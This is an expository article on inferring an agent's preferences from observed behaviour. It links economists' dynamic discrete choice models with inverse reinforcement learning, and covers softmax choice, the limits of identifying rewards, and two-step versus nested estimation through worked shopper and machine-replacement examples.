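# Inferring preferences from observed behaviour when the policy behind it must be estimated

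## What does inferring preferences from behaviour involve?

Inferring preferences from behaviour means using a record of what an agent did to work out what it wanted. The agent may be a driver, a shopper, a firm or a machine. Economists have done this since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, mostly to forecast how people will respond to a new tax or price. Computer scientists took it up around 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, mostly to give machines goals that are hard to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they share most of their mathematics.

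They also share the difficulty that nobody observes the rule by which an agent chooses. The observer has to estimate that rule from a limited record of behaviour, and then make an assumption about how the rule arises from what the agent wants.

### An agent that chooses over time

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) for the next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ. The reward function, which economists call utility, measures how much the agent values taking action a in state s. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of rewards with each step into the future.

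Suppose someone decides each evening whether to go shopping or stay in. The fridge is either full or empty. Staying in with a full fridge means a proper dinner, worth 2, and uses up the food. Staying in with an empty fridge means toast, worth 0. Shopping is a chore, worth −1, and leaves the fridge full the next evening. Let γ be 0.9.

A policy, written π(a|s), is the agent's rule of action: the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted reward from there onwards, and the Q-function Q(s,a) is the same total when the agent takes action a first:

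Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q will shop when the fridge is empty and stay in when it is full. Under that policy, a full fridge has value 5.79 and an empty one 4.21. With an empty fridge, shopping has a Q of −1 + 0.9 × 5.79 = 4.21, while staying in has a Q of 0.9 × 4.21 = 3.79. The agent therefore shops, even though shopping has a lower immediate reward (−1) than staying in (0). Because Q combines immediate reward with expected future reward, an observer who wants to infer the reward from the agent's choices has to separate the two.

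### The inverse problem, and why copying is not enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function as given and computes a good policy. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. They considered both the case where the observer knows the whole policy and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. In both cases, many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

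The idea is older than the name. Rudolf Kalman worked on a version for linear control systems in 1964. In a footnote to his 1987 study of bus maintenance, John Rust described his work as solving the "inverse" of the usual engineering problem.

One can also predict or reproduce behaviour by copying the policy without inferring the rewards. Machine learning researchers call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning, and it can work well while circumstances stay the same. But suppose the fridge breaks and any shopping spoils before the next evening. The copied policy would still predict a trip to the shop whenever the fridge is empty. Anyone who knows the rewards can work out that the person will stay in, because shopping now loses 1 unit of reward and gains nothing. Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a much smaller change, such as a different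 level of noise in the transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

Economists face the same problem when a government considers a policy it has never tried. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour doesn't directly show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under different taxes. In robotics, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an inferred reward still works when the environment changes after learning. In one case they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained by imitation failed completely, but a robot trained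 afresh on the inferred reward learned a new way to crawl.

This advantage depends on recovering the right reward, or one close enough. Some changes to a reward, such as potential shaping, do not affect behaviour in the old environment but alter it in a new one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) guarantees transfer to any new environment only when the observer has watched at least two experts in sufficiently different environments. With a single expert, its guarantee covers only small changes to the environment.

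### Softmax choice

The agent so far never wavers, and real people do. If the shopper stays in on even one empty-fridge evening, the rewards above cannot explain the record at all. Most work in both fields therefore assumes softmax choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ), summing over all actions b.

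The number τ is the temperature. Near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action; at very high temperatures it chooses almost at random. The values have to allow for the agent's future wavering too, so the value of a state is no longer the largest Q but a smoothed maximum:

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ).

This equation and the earlier one for Q together form the soft Bellman equation. Solving it with τ = 1 predicts that the shopper goes shopping on 55% of evenings when the fridge is empty and 14% of evenings when it is full. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula shows that τ times the log of the odds between two actions equals the difference in their Q. When the fridge is empty, Q is 0.21 higher for shopping than for not shopping, although the immediate reward is 1 lower.

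Economists hold that choices which look random to an observer are not random to the agent. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month which engines to replace. Rust had ten years of monthly records on 104 buses. He wanted to infer costs that were not in the records, such as the loss of passengers' goodwill that Zurcher expected from a breakdown. Mileage alone did not determine Zurcher's decisions. Among buses of a single 1979 model, he replaced engines at anything from 124,800 to 273,400 miles. Rust assumed that Zurcher saw things about each bus that the records left out.

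Each action a carries an extra reward ε(a) that the agent sees and the observer does not, and the agent picks the action with the largest total, Q(s,a) + ε(a). Suppose the extra rewards are drawn independently each period from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities) with mean zero and scale τ. The largest total then also has a Gumbel distribution, because the probability that every total falls below a given level is the product of the separate probabilities, and for these Gumbel variables that product is again a Gumbel distribution. Its mean is τ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ), which is the smoothed maximum in the soft Bellman equation. The softmax formula gives the probability that a particular action has the largest total.

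Machine learning researchers reached the formula through entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by features such as road type and number of turns. Many distributions over routes match the average features of the drivers' trips, and they chose the one with the highest entropy because it adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the data. A route's probability in that distribution is proportional to the exponential of its reward, at least when each action has only one possible outcome. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

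The same distribution also describes an agent that maximises reward plus τ times the entropy of its policy. In a single state, such an agent chooses probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ q(a)Q(s,a) − τ Σ q(a) log q(a). At the maximum, Q(s,a) − τ log q(a) is the same for every action, so q(a) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives the smoothed maximum again.

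It matters that the formula uses the smoothed values, because unsmoothed ones can give equally good routes different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues describe three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. Softmax choice over unsmoothed values splits the drivers evenly at the first junction, so the lone route gets half of them and the others get a quarter each. With smoothed values and τ = 1, the shared turn's value rises by log 2 because it leads to two routes, so two thirds of the drivers take it and each route gets one third.

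Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two accounts are the same model. With mean-zero Gumbel shocks of scale 1 and an entropy bonus of weight 1, the same reward function and discount factor produce the same Q-function, policy and distribution of observed behaviour in both. This equivalence requires causal entropy, a refinement published by Ziebart and others in 2010 that counts only the randomness in the agent's choice of action. The 2008 method measured the entropy of whole paths, which includes the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this biases the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

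An observer therefore cannot determine which account is true from any amount of such data. Rawat and Rust, as economists, doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policy, while Gleave and Toyer treat the bonus as a way of modelling random mistakes. The difference matters in practice. If Zurcher replaced an engine early because he had heard it knocking, the replacement served his aims and a system built to help him should do the same, but it should not if he had misread the odometer.

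### Where approximation enters

The formulas above give the exact policy for a known reward. An observer who infers the reward from behaviour has to approximate, and can do so at three points.

The observer estimates the policy from finite data. Over 20 evenings with an empty fridge, the shopper goes out on about 11, but 9 or 13 would not be unusual. The true Q difference is 0.21, but the observer would compute −0.20 from 9 evenings out and 0.62 from 13. A longer record reduces this kind of error if it includes the states and actions that matter. The observer can use the finite data either to estimate the policy first and compute the reward from it, which is two-step estimation, or to fit the reward directly.

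The observer usually assumes the behavioural model, which maps a reward function to the policy that an agent with that reward would follow. The model includes softmax choice, the discount factor and the agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to. Suppose the observer knows the shopper's policy perfectly but wrongly assumes that the shopper never thinks ahead. The observer will then interpret the Q difference of 0.21 as a difference in immediate reward and conclude that the shopper mildly enjoys shopping. More data will only make the observer more confident in that conclusion. Rust tested whether Zurcher was myopic in this sense. A later replication, *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, found discrepancies in how the original data had been processed. Correcting them changed the estimates modestly and left the results of the myopia tests essentially unchanged.

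The remaining possibility is to learn the behavioural model along with the reward, rather than assuming it. However, several combinations of model and reward may fit behaviour in one environment equally well. A short-sighted person who likes shopping and a far-sighted one who dislikes it can produce identical records, both on evenings when the fridge is full and on evenings when it is empty. If the fridge breaks, the short-sighted person still shops 55% of the time, while the far-sighted one drops to 27%. The observer needs outside information to choose between such combinations. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis in which the researchers could safely assume the reward, since a server wants to win the game, and could infer the players' beliefs about their own serves instead.

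Reward modelling from human comparisons is the one-step case. A person sees two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. The choice has no later consequences, so there is no future value to subtract and Q is the reward. If the person follows softmax choice, the probability of picking A is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))/τ)). A reward model is a network trained to predict these picks, and it learns r up to an added constant and the scale that τ sets. The observer still has a finite number of comparisons and must still assume or learn how picks relate to preferences. Gleave and Toyer note that comparisons, unlike watching behaviour, let an observer ask about situations that a demonstrator would never have entered, though answering takes more mental effort from the person being asked.

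## If the policy were known exactly, what could be learned about the reward?

Suppose an observer could watch the shopper for ever. Softmax choice gives every action a positive probability, so both actions would keep occurring in both states, and their frequencies would settle at the true probabilities. The observer would then know the policy exactly. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that infinitely many reward functions could produce such a policy, even if the observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature, and more data of the same kind cannot narrow them down.

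The simplest wrong answer is the zero reward, which fits any agent that always takes a best action. Softmax choice rules out this answer for the shopper but leaves other wrong answers possible. With zero reward, the shopper would shop on half of all evenings, whatever was in the fridge.

### Potential shaping

Assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and change the reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′), summing over next states s′.

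Potential shaping assigns each state a number, called its potential. At each step, it adds the current state's potential to the reward and subtracts the next state's discounted potential. The following step adds that potential back, so over a long run everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

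In the shopper example, a potential of −1.5 for a full fridge and 0 for an empty one raises the reward for shopping with an empty fridge from −1 to 0.35 and lowers the reward for a proper dinner from 2 to 0.5. The reward for shopping with a full fridge goes from −1 to −1.15, and toast stays at 0. A person with these rewards mildly enjoys shopping when the fridge is empty and doesn't care much about dinner, but they shop exactly as often, in both states, as the person who hates shopping and loves dinner.

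Under softmax choice with fixed transitions, discount factor and temperature, two rewards give the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) established this for the economists' model in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, and Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for agents with an entropy bonus.

To prove the first direction, suppose that r̃ is a shaped version of r, and that Q and V solve the soft Bellman equation for r. Then Q + Φ and V + Φ solve the equation for r̃. Adding Φ(s) to the Q of every action in a state raises the smoothed maximum by Φ(s) too, and the expected discounted potential that shaping subtracts from the reward cancels the one added to the continuation value. The soft Bellman equation has only one solution, so Q + Φ and V + Φ are the soft values for r̃. The softmax formula depends only on differences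 in Q between actions in the same state, and adding Φ(s) to every action leaves those differences the same, so the policy is unchanged.

For the other direction, take logarithms of the softmax formula. For any reward r with policy π and value V,

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

If r₁ and r₂ have the same policy, subtracting one equation from the other removes the log π term. The two rewards therefore differ only by potential shaping, with Φ equal to the difference between their value functions.

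The same equation shows how large the ambiguity is. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can substitute any function of the state for V and get a reward that produces the observed policy and has that function as its value. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. One number per state is therefore undetermined. The shopper's reward has four numbers, and the two observed shopping rates leave two of them undetermined.

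*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In these spaces, behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined on events of probability zero.

### The log policy fits perfectly

The simplest choice of value function is V = 0 everywhere, for which the equation above gives the reward τ log π(a|s). For the shopper, with τ = 1, this reward is −0.59 for shopping and −0.81 for staying in when the fridge is empty, and −1.94 for shopping and −0.16 for staying in when it is full.

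Setting the reward to log π(a|s) reproduces the policy. The exponentials of these rewards are the action probabilities, which add up to 1, so the smoothed maximum is log 1 = 0 in every state. Future value is then zero, Q equals the reward, and softmax choice returns π. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that no reward achieves a higher likelihood than this one. An observer can therefore get a perfect fit by copying the policy and using its logarithm as the reward.

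So a good fit is no evidence that an inferred reward is the right one. Testing predictions on new evenings does not help, since using the log policy as the reward predicts those equally well. A good fit is also no evidence for the softmax model, because the construction works for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, including that of someone who decides whether to shop by flipping a coin. Behaviour in a single environment can count against the model only if the observer restricts the reward, for instance by making it depend on a few measured features.

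The log policy can still be used as a reward to compare policies if the environment and discount factor stay the same. Shaping then adds the same amount to the value of every policy that starts from a given state, so the differences between policies do not change. Starting from an empty fridge, shopping every evening has a true value of −10 and never shopping has a value of 0. With the log policy as the reward, the values are −18.06 and −8.06, which are both wrong but still differ by the correct amount, 10. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this to compare policies without choosing one reward. The missing numbers matter for learning what the agent likes, or for predicting what it will do when the transitions or the discount factor change.

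### Temperature

The theorem assumes that the temperature τ is known, but we cannot infer it from behaviour either. If we double every reward and double τ, the solution of the soft Bellman equation doubles, so Q/τ and the policy stay the same. A careful person with mild preferences can therefore behave identically to an erratic person with strong ones. Behaviour determines the reward divided by τ, up to shaping. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting τ to 1 and reading the rewards in those units. They also assume that the discount factor is known, because inferring it from choices requires further assumptions or other information.

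Assuming the wrong temperature is fairly harmless if there is only one agent. It multiplies every recovered reward by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It is less harmless when an observer wants to weigh one person's wishes against another's. If one shopper's log odds respond twice as strongly as another's to the state of the fridge, the first shopper may care twice as much about dinner or may be half as noisy.

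### What exact optimality hides

A perfectly rational agent's behaviour reveals less about its reward than the behaviour of an agent that sometimes takes the worse action. Under softmax choice, how often an agent takes the worse of two actions shows how much worse that action is. A perfectly rational agent never takes the worse action, so its choices don't show the size of the difference.

Skalse and Abate describe exactly which rewards fit an agent that always acts optimally. The observer may pick any value function, give the optimal actions rewards that make them worth that value, and give every other action any reward that leaves it worth less. If the shopper always shops when the fridge is empty and always stays in when it is full, the record would be the same whether an evening of toast was worth 0 or −1,000.

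The inferred reward still leads to the right optimal policy in the same environment, but it can badly misrank suboptimal policies. If toast has a reward of 0, never shopping (worth 0 from an empty fridge) beats shopping every evening (worth −10). If toast has a reward of −1,000, never shopping is worth −10,000 and the ranking reverses. Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals, or at least some disagreement about the ranking, are possible in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. The guarantee about optimal policies also holds only if the observer sees every action that ties for best, and an agent that habitually breaks ties the same way will not show some of them.

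Skalse and Abate compare this with two versions of softmax choice. In one, the agent weighs each action by what it would be worth if all later choices were optimal; in the other, it uses the smoothed values. Both versions leave the same ambiguity, which consists of potential shaping and, if the reward may also depend on the next state, moving reward between possible outcomes without changing the average. For example, a coin toss that pays 10 or nothing leads to the same behaviour as a certain 5. Neither shaping nor moving reward in this way affects the ranking of policies in the original environment, so Skalse and Abate regard the ambiguity as unproblematic there, provided the agent follows the assumed model.

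| Behavioural model | What the exact policy leaves open | Is the ranking of policies known? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax choice, temperature known | potential shaping | yes |
| Softmax choice, temperature unknown | potential shaping and a positive scale | yes |
| Exact optimality | the value function, and how bad each non-optimal action is | usually only which policies are best |

The table applies to rewards that depend on the state and action, used in the environment where the observer inferred them.

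### Assumptions that pick out one reward

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give an everyday example of the problem. If someone moves from A to B, we cannot tell whether they like B or dislike A. Deciding between the two requires information that the behaviour does not contain. Under softmax choice with τ fixed, one extra number per state is enough to determine the reward.

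Economists usually get these numbers from an anchor action, whose reward the observer claims to know in every state. The anchor is often doing nothing or keeping to the status quo, with its reward set to zero. Kang calls this a normalisation rather than a restriction, because any softmax policy is compatible with any anchor. This also means that no behaviour in the same environment can show that the anchor is wrong.

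For the shopper, the obvious "do nothing" action is staying in. Setting its reward to zero in both states gives a reward of 0.80 for shopping with an empty fridge, so the observer wrongly concludes that the shopper enjoys it. Staying in is not equally good in the two states, since it includes a proper dinner in one and toast in the other. Setting the reward for shopping to zero works much better, because the shopper dislikes shopping equally in both states. Every reward then comes out exactly 1 too high, and a constant shift changes no decision. All the rewards below produce the same behaviour.

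| Assumption | Shop, empty fridge | Stay in, empty | Shop, full fridge | Stay in, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Value is zero everywhere (log policy) | −0.59 | −0.81 | −1.94 | −0.16 |
| Staying in is worth 0 | 0.80 | 0 | −1.20 | 0 |
| Shopping is worth 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The two actions average 0 in each state | −0.05 | 0.05 | −1.05 | 1.05 |

The last row belongs to a broader family of normalisations. The observer picks a reference policy μ and fixes the average reward under it in each state:

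Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), summing over actions a.

If μ always picks the same action, this is an anchor. If μ weights all actions equally and g is zero, the rewards in each state must sum to zero, which is convenient but no more likely to be true of the agent than an anchor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes a case where g can come from data instead. Suppose the reward is a measurable outcome of medical treatment, and a hospital has records of patients' conditions and outcomes under its usual care. The average outcome for each condition then supplies g, with the doctors' policy as μ. Unlike a convention, these records provide information about the missing numbers.

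Other methods choose a reward for mathematical convenience or simplicity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one by a least-squares criterion. Shehab and colleagues allow the reward to change over time, which adds to the ambiguity at every step. They then look for the reward that changes least often or uses the fewest features. Their algorithm finds a reward with the smallest possible number of changes, but it can't show whether the agent's preferences are really that stable.

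A deadline can help too. Suppose the shopper is moving out on a known date and food left behind is worth nothing. Shopping on the last evening has no future benefit, so the shopper would do it on only 27% of last evenings with an empty fridge. An observer who saw many such evenings could calculate the dislike of shopping directly from that rate. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour over a known finite horizon can determine the reward up to a constant, if the reward stays the same throughout, the observer knows the value of the final state and the actions have sufficiently varied effects. The crucial assumption here is that the shopper's tastes don't change as the move approaches.

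### State-only rewards

A stronger assumption is that the reward depends only on the state, so two actions can differ in value only because of where they lead. Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the behaviour. In both of the shopper's states, shopping leads to a full fridge and staying in leads to an empty one. If the reward depended only on the state, the two actions would differ in value by the same amount in both states, and the shopper would go out equally often in each. The observed rates are 55% and 14%, so the assumption fails here, because the shopper cares about the chore and the dinner, which both depend on the action.

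Even if a state-only reward fits the policy, it may not be the only one that does. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when every non-constant function of the state has, in at least one state, an expected next value that depends on the action taken. If the expected next value of some non-constant function never depends on the action, the observer can use that function as a potential to construct a second state-only reward that fits equally well.

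An environment that alternates between day and night fails this condition. Every action taken in a day state leads to a night state, and vice versa. Adding c to the reward of every day state and subtracting c/γ from that of every night state does not change the agent's behaviour, so an observer could not learn whether the agent prefers days to nights.

### What adversarial methods recover

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind Fu and colleagues' four-legged robot, tries to separate the reward from the shaping automatically. It trains two models against each other. A classifier looks at a step (state, action and next state) and estimates whether it came from the expert or from a learner. The learner adjusts its policy so that its steps look more like the expert's. The classifier's estimated probability that a step came from the expert has a fixed form,

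D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy and f is a learned score that serves as its reward.

At the ideal solution, the learner behaves exactly like the expert, and the classifier can do no better than D = 1/2. That happens only if exp(f) = π(a|s), so f is the logarithm of the expert's policy. Fu and colleagues derive this result and warn that such a score may be of little use once the environment changes. Kang observes that economists obtain the same information by estimating choice probabilities directly. Training the learner and classifier against each other therefore adds no information about why the agent acts as it does.

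To get further, Fu and colleagues build shaping into the score:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

They intend g to become the reward and h to absorb the potential. Kang sets out four conditions under which this works.

The true reward and the modelled reward must both depend on the state alone. If g may also depend on the action, then for every h there is a g that makes the total equal to the log policy, so the reward is as ambiguous as it was without the restriction.

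The transitions must be deterministic. The log policy does not depend on which next state occurs, but h(s′) does, so in a random environment the score may be unable to match the log policy. Later variants replace h(s′) with its expected value. This removes the mismatch, but recovering the reward still requires the condition on expected next values from the previous section.

The states must also be linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Let Δ be the difference between h and the true value function. When the score equals the log policy, g(s) − r(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0 for every possible step. Only the last term depends on the next state, so Δ must be equal at all the states that can follow the current one. If all states are linked, Δ is a constant c, and g equals the true reward plus (1 − γ)c. Cao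 and colleagues add a correction for random environments, where links alone are not enough. For example, if the only available action can lead to any state, all states are linked, but the agent makes no choices that could reveal its reward.

Finally, training must reach the ideal solution. If the learner has not matched the expert, or the classifier is not flexible enough, the score may not equal the log policy, and the argument depends on that equality.

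An experiment by Fu and colleagues shows the effect of the first condition. In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state gave any reward, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant when g was state-only, but returned a shaped reward when g could also depend on the action. The restriction was correct in this case because the true reward was state-only by construction. The restriction can also worsen performance when the method is used purely for imitation. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,840, although the gap was much smaller on their other tasks.

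Kang prefers to keep the anchor action. It permits rewards that depend on actions, works in random environments and does not need linked states, but it requires the observer to know what one action is worth in every state.

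## How is a reward computed from an estimated policy?

Under softmax choice, behaviour determines the reward except for one number per state. An anchor action supplies that number, and the rest of the reward can then be calculated from the policy. Two-step estimation first estimates the policy, which requires no theory of what the agent wants, and then does this calculation.

Hotz and Miller (1993) introduced the approach in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* to save computing time. They studied how married couples in a 1975 American survey chose between no contraception, temporary contraception and sterilisation. A couple's state depended on when each of their children was born, so there were a very large number of possible states. The usual method would have required solving the couple's lifetime decision problem across all those states again for each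 set of preferences tested.

### From choice probabilities to rewards

Set the temperature to 1, and let a₀ be the anchor action, with a reward of zero in every state. The softmax formula divides exp(Q(s,a)) by a sum of exponentials, and that sum equals exp(V(s)). Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

The observer has an estimate of the left side but knows neither term on the right. Subtracting the anchor's equation from that of another action removes V:

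log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀).

This is the Hotz–Miller inversion for softmax choice. Hotz and Miller proved more generally that, for any known distribution of the agent's unseen extra rewards that has a density, the choice probabilities in a state determine the differences in value between its actions. The Gumbel distribution is convenient because it makes the inverse a logarithm. However, the observer has to assume the distribution, and a different one would give different values for the same probabilities.

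The inversion gives differences in Q but not their level, which comes from the anchor. Rearranging the first equation for the anchor gives V(s) = Q(s,a₀) − log π(a₀|s). Since the anchor has no immediate reward, its Q consists entirely of future value, γ Σ p(s′|s,a₀) V(s′). Therefore

V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a₀) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

Only V is unknown here. There is one linear equation for each state, and because γ is below 1, the equations have exactly one solution. The remaining two lines follow directly:

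Q(s,a) = V(s) + log π(a|s)

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The term −log π(a₀|s) measures how much the agent gains from being free to take actions other than the anchor. This gain is close to zero if the agent nearly always takes the anchor, and about 3 if it takes the anchor one time in twenty. The equation for V adds up these gains along a path on which the agent takes the anchor at every step, even if no real agent would follow such a path.

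If the anchor has a known nonzero reward g(s), g(s) is added to the right side of the equation for V. If the temperature is known but isn't 1, it multiplies every logarithm.

### A machine that wears out

Suppose a machine is either Good or Worn, and each month its owner either replaces it or runs it. If the owner replaces it, the machine is Good the next month, and if the owner runs it, the machine is Worn. Replacing is the anchor, with reward 0, and γ is 0.9. The owner replaces a Good machine with probability 0.05 and a Worn one with probability 0.5.

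Replacing a Good machine leads back to Good, so V(Good) appears on both sides of its equation:

V(Good) = −log 0.05 + 0.9 V(Good), so V(Good) = 2.996 / 0.1 = 29.96.

Replacing a Worn machine also leads to Good:

V(Worn) = −log 0.5 + 0.9 × 29.96 = 0.69 + 26.96 = 27.65.

The other quantities follow from the two formulas above.

| | Good | Worn |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replacing | 0.05 | 0.5 |
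| V | 29.96 | 27.65 |
| Q of replacing | 26.96 | 26.96 |
| Q of running | 29.91 | 26.96 |
| Future part of the Q of running (0.9 × 27.65) | 24.89 | 24.89 |
| Reward for running | 5.02 | 2.07 |

The owner of a Worn machine is equally likely to run or replace it, so the two actions have the same Q. Running it leaves the owner with a Worn machine next month instead of a Good one, which lowers discounted future value by 0.9 × (29.96 − 27.65) = 2.07. The immediate reward for running must therefore be 2.07 higher than the reward for replacing.

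Replacing a machine is not really free, so these rewards are only relative. If running a Good machine costs the owner nothing, we can subtract 5.02 from every reward without changing any decision. Replacement then costs 5.02, and a month with a Worn machine costs 2.94. We can convert these units into money if we know the price of a replacement. Rust obtained replacement costs from Zurcher, averaging $9,499 per engine for the newer buses, and used them to identify more of the cost function than he could from the decisions alone. If the machine in the example cost that much to replace, one unit would be worth about $1,893, and a month with a Worn machine would cost about $5,575.

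### Solving the agent's problem for each guess

Rust's method for the bus engines, the nested fixed-point algorithm, works in the opposite direction, starting from a guess at the reward and predicting behaviour. *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm* describes it as solving the agent's problem numerically inside an ordinary search for the parameters that make the data most likely. An inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for the current guess and computes the policy. An outer loop calculates how probable the recorded actions are under that policy and adjusts the guess.

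For the machine, suppose the first guess is that running it is worth 5 when Good and 1 when Worn. Solving the owner's problem with those rewards predicts that the owner replaces 6% of Good machines and 78% of Worn ones. The observed replacement rate for Worn machines is only 50%, so running one must be worth more than 1. The search ends at rewards of 5.02 and 2.07, the same answer as before, because two unknown rewards can match two observed rates exactly.

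The two methods can disagree when the observer describes the reward with fewer parameters, as economists normally do with both. Rust described operating costs using a function of mileage that had only a few parameters. Each month's decision about any bus then provides information about costs at every mileage, and the observer doesn't need a separate estimate of the policy.

Even with the restriction, Rust could not recover everything he was interested in. Operating cost in his model included maintenance and the expected cost of breakdowns, counting towing, repairs and lost goodwill. He had no records of maintenance spending or breakdowns, so he could not separate these parts.

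The main disadvantage of the nested method is the inner loop, which the computer has to run again for every guess. Simple repeated substitution multiplies the error in the solution by γ on each pass, so reducing the error a millionfold takes about 130 passes when γ is 0.9 and about 1,375 when γ is 0.99. Each pass covers every state and action. One measurement divided into 100 levels gives 100 states, but four such measurements give 100 million. Kang points out that the inner loop also needs the transition probabilities, so any error in estimating them passes into the solution.

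Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, let a solver adjust the reward and the values together, requiring the Bellman equation to hold only at the end. This gives the same estimates without solving the agent's problem for each guess of the reward, and they reported that it could be faster on simulated versions of Zurcher's problem. Iskhakov, Lee, Rust and colleagues (2016) replied in *Comment on "Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models"* that the comparison had used a slow inner loop. Rust's 1987 version of that loop switches from repeated substitution to Newton's method, which converges much faster near the solution. With that version, the two approaches ran at similar speeds.

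Machine learning researchers arrived at the nested method independently. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proves that the nested method is equivalent to maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Both methods adjust the reward until the predicted behaviour has the same average features as the recorded behaviour.

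### What two-step estimation saves, and what it needs

Hotz and Miller's estimator restricts the reward to a few parameters. It uses the estimated choice probabilities to calculate the future value of each choice, then finds the parameters that make predicted choices match the recorded ones. The estimated probabilities stay fixed during this search, so the estimator never has to solve the agent's decision problem.

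The two-step method can be much faster than the nested one. In the longest-running test by Sanghvi and colleagues, on a 64-by-64 grid scattered with coloured objects, the nested method took almost three hours and the two-step method took under two minutes. On a task with 10,000 states in which a car has to climb a hill, the nested method took 70 minutes and the two-step method took a little over three minutes.

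The drawback of the two-step method is that it needs good estimates of the choice probabilities, including those in states the agent rarely visits. In one environment tested by Sanghvi and colleagues, every square was a path, an obstacle or a goal, and the reward depended only on which it was. The nested method did well with few recorded trajectories, since seeing the agent avoid some obstacles was enough to learn about all of them. The two-step method did poorly until it had more data, because it had to estimate what the agent does in particular squares. The nested method lost this advantage in their hill-climbing task, where every state had its own feature. There, both methods did poorly with little data and became equally good at around 400 trajectories.

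Aguirregabiria and Mira published a compromise in 2002. It starts with the two-step method, computes the policy that the inferred reward implies, and uses that policy as the new estimate. Repeating the process leads to the nested method's answer if the first estimate was close enough. On the 64-by-64 grid, the process took under six minutes.

Hotz and Miller had to deal with rare states themselves, because few couples in a survey share exactly the same history of births, and some possible histories don't appear at all. They estimated each probability from couples with similar histories, giving closer matches more weight. Their method still needs a sample in which every feasible history has some chance of appearing. The nested method can in principle work with records of only the first few periods, because it calculates what the agent would do later, but it then relies on the model for choices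 nobody has observed.

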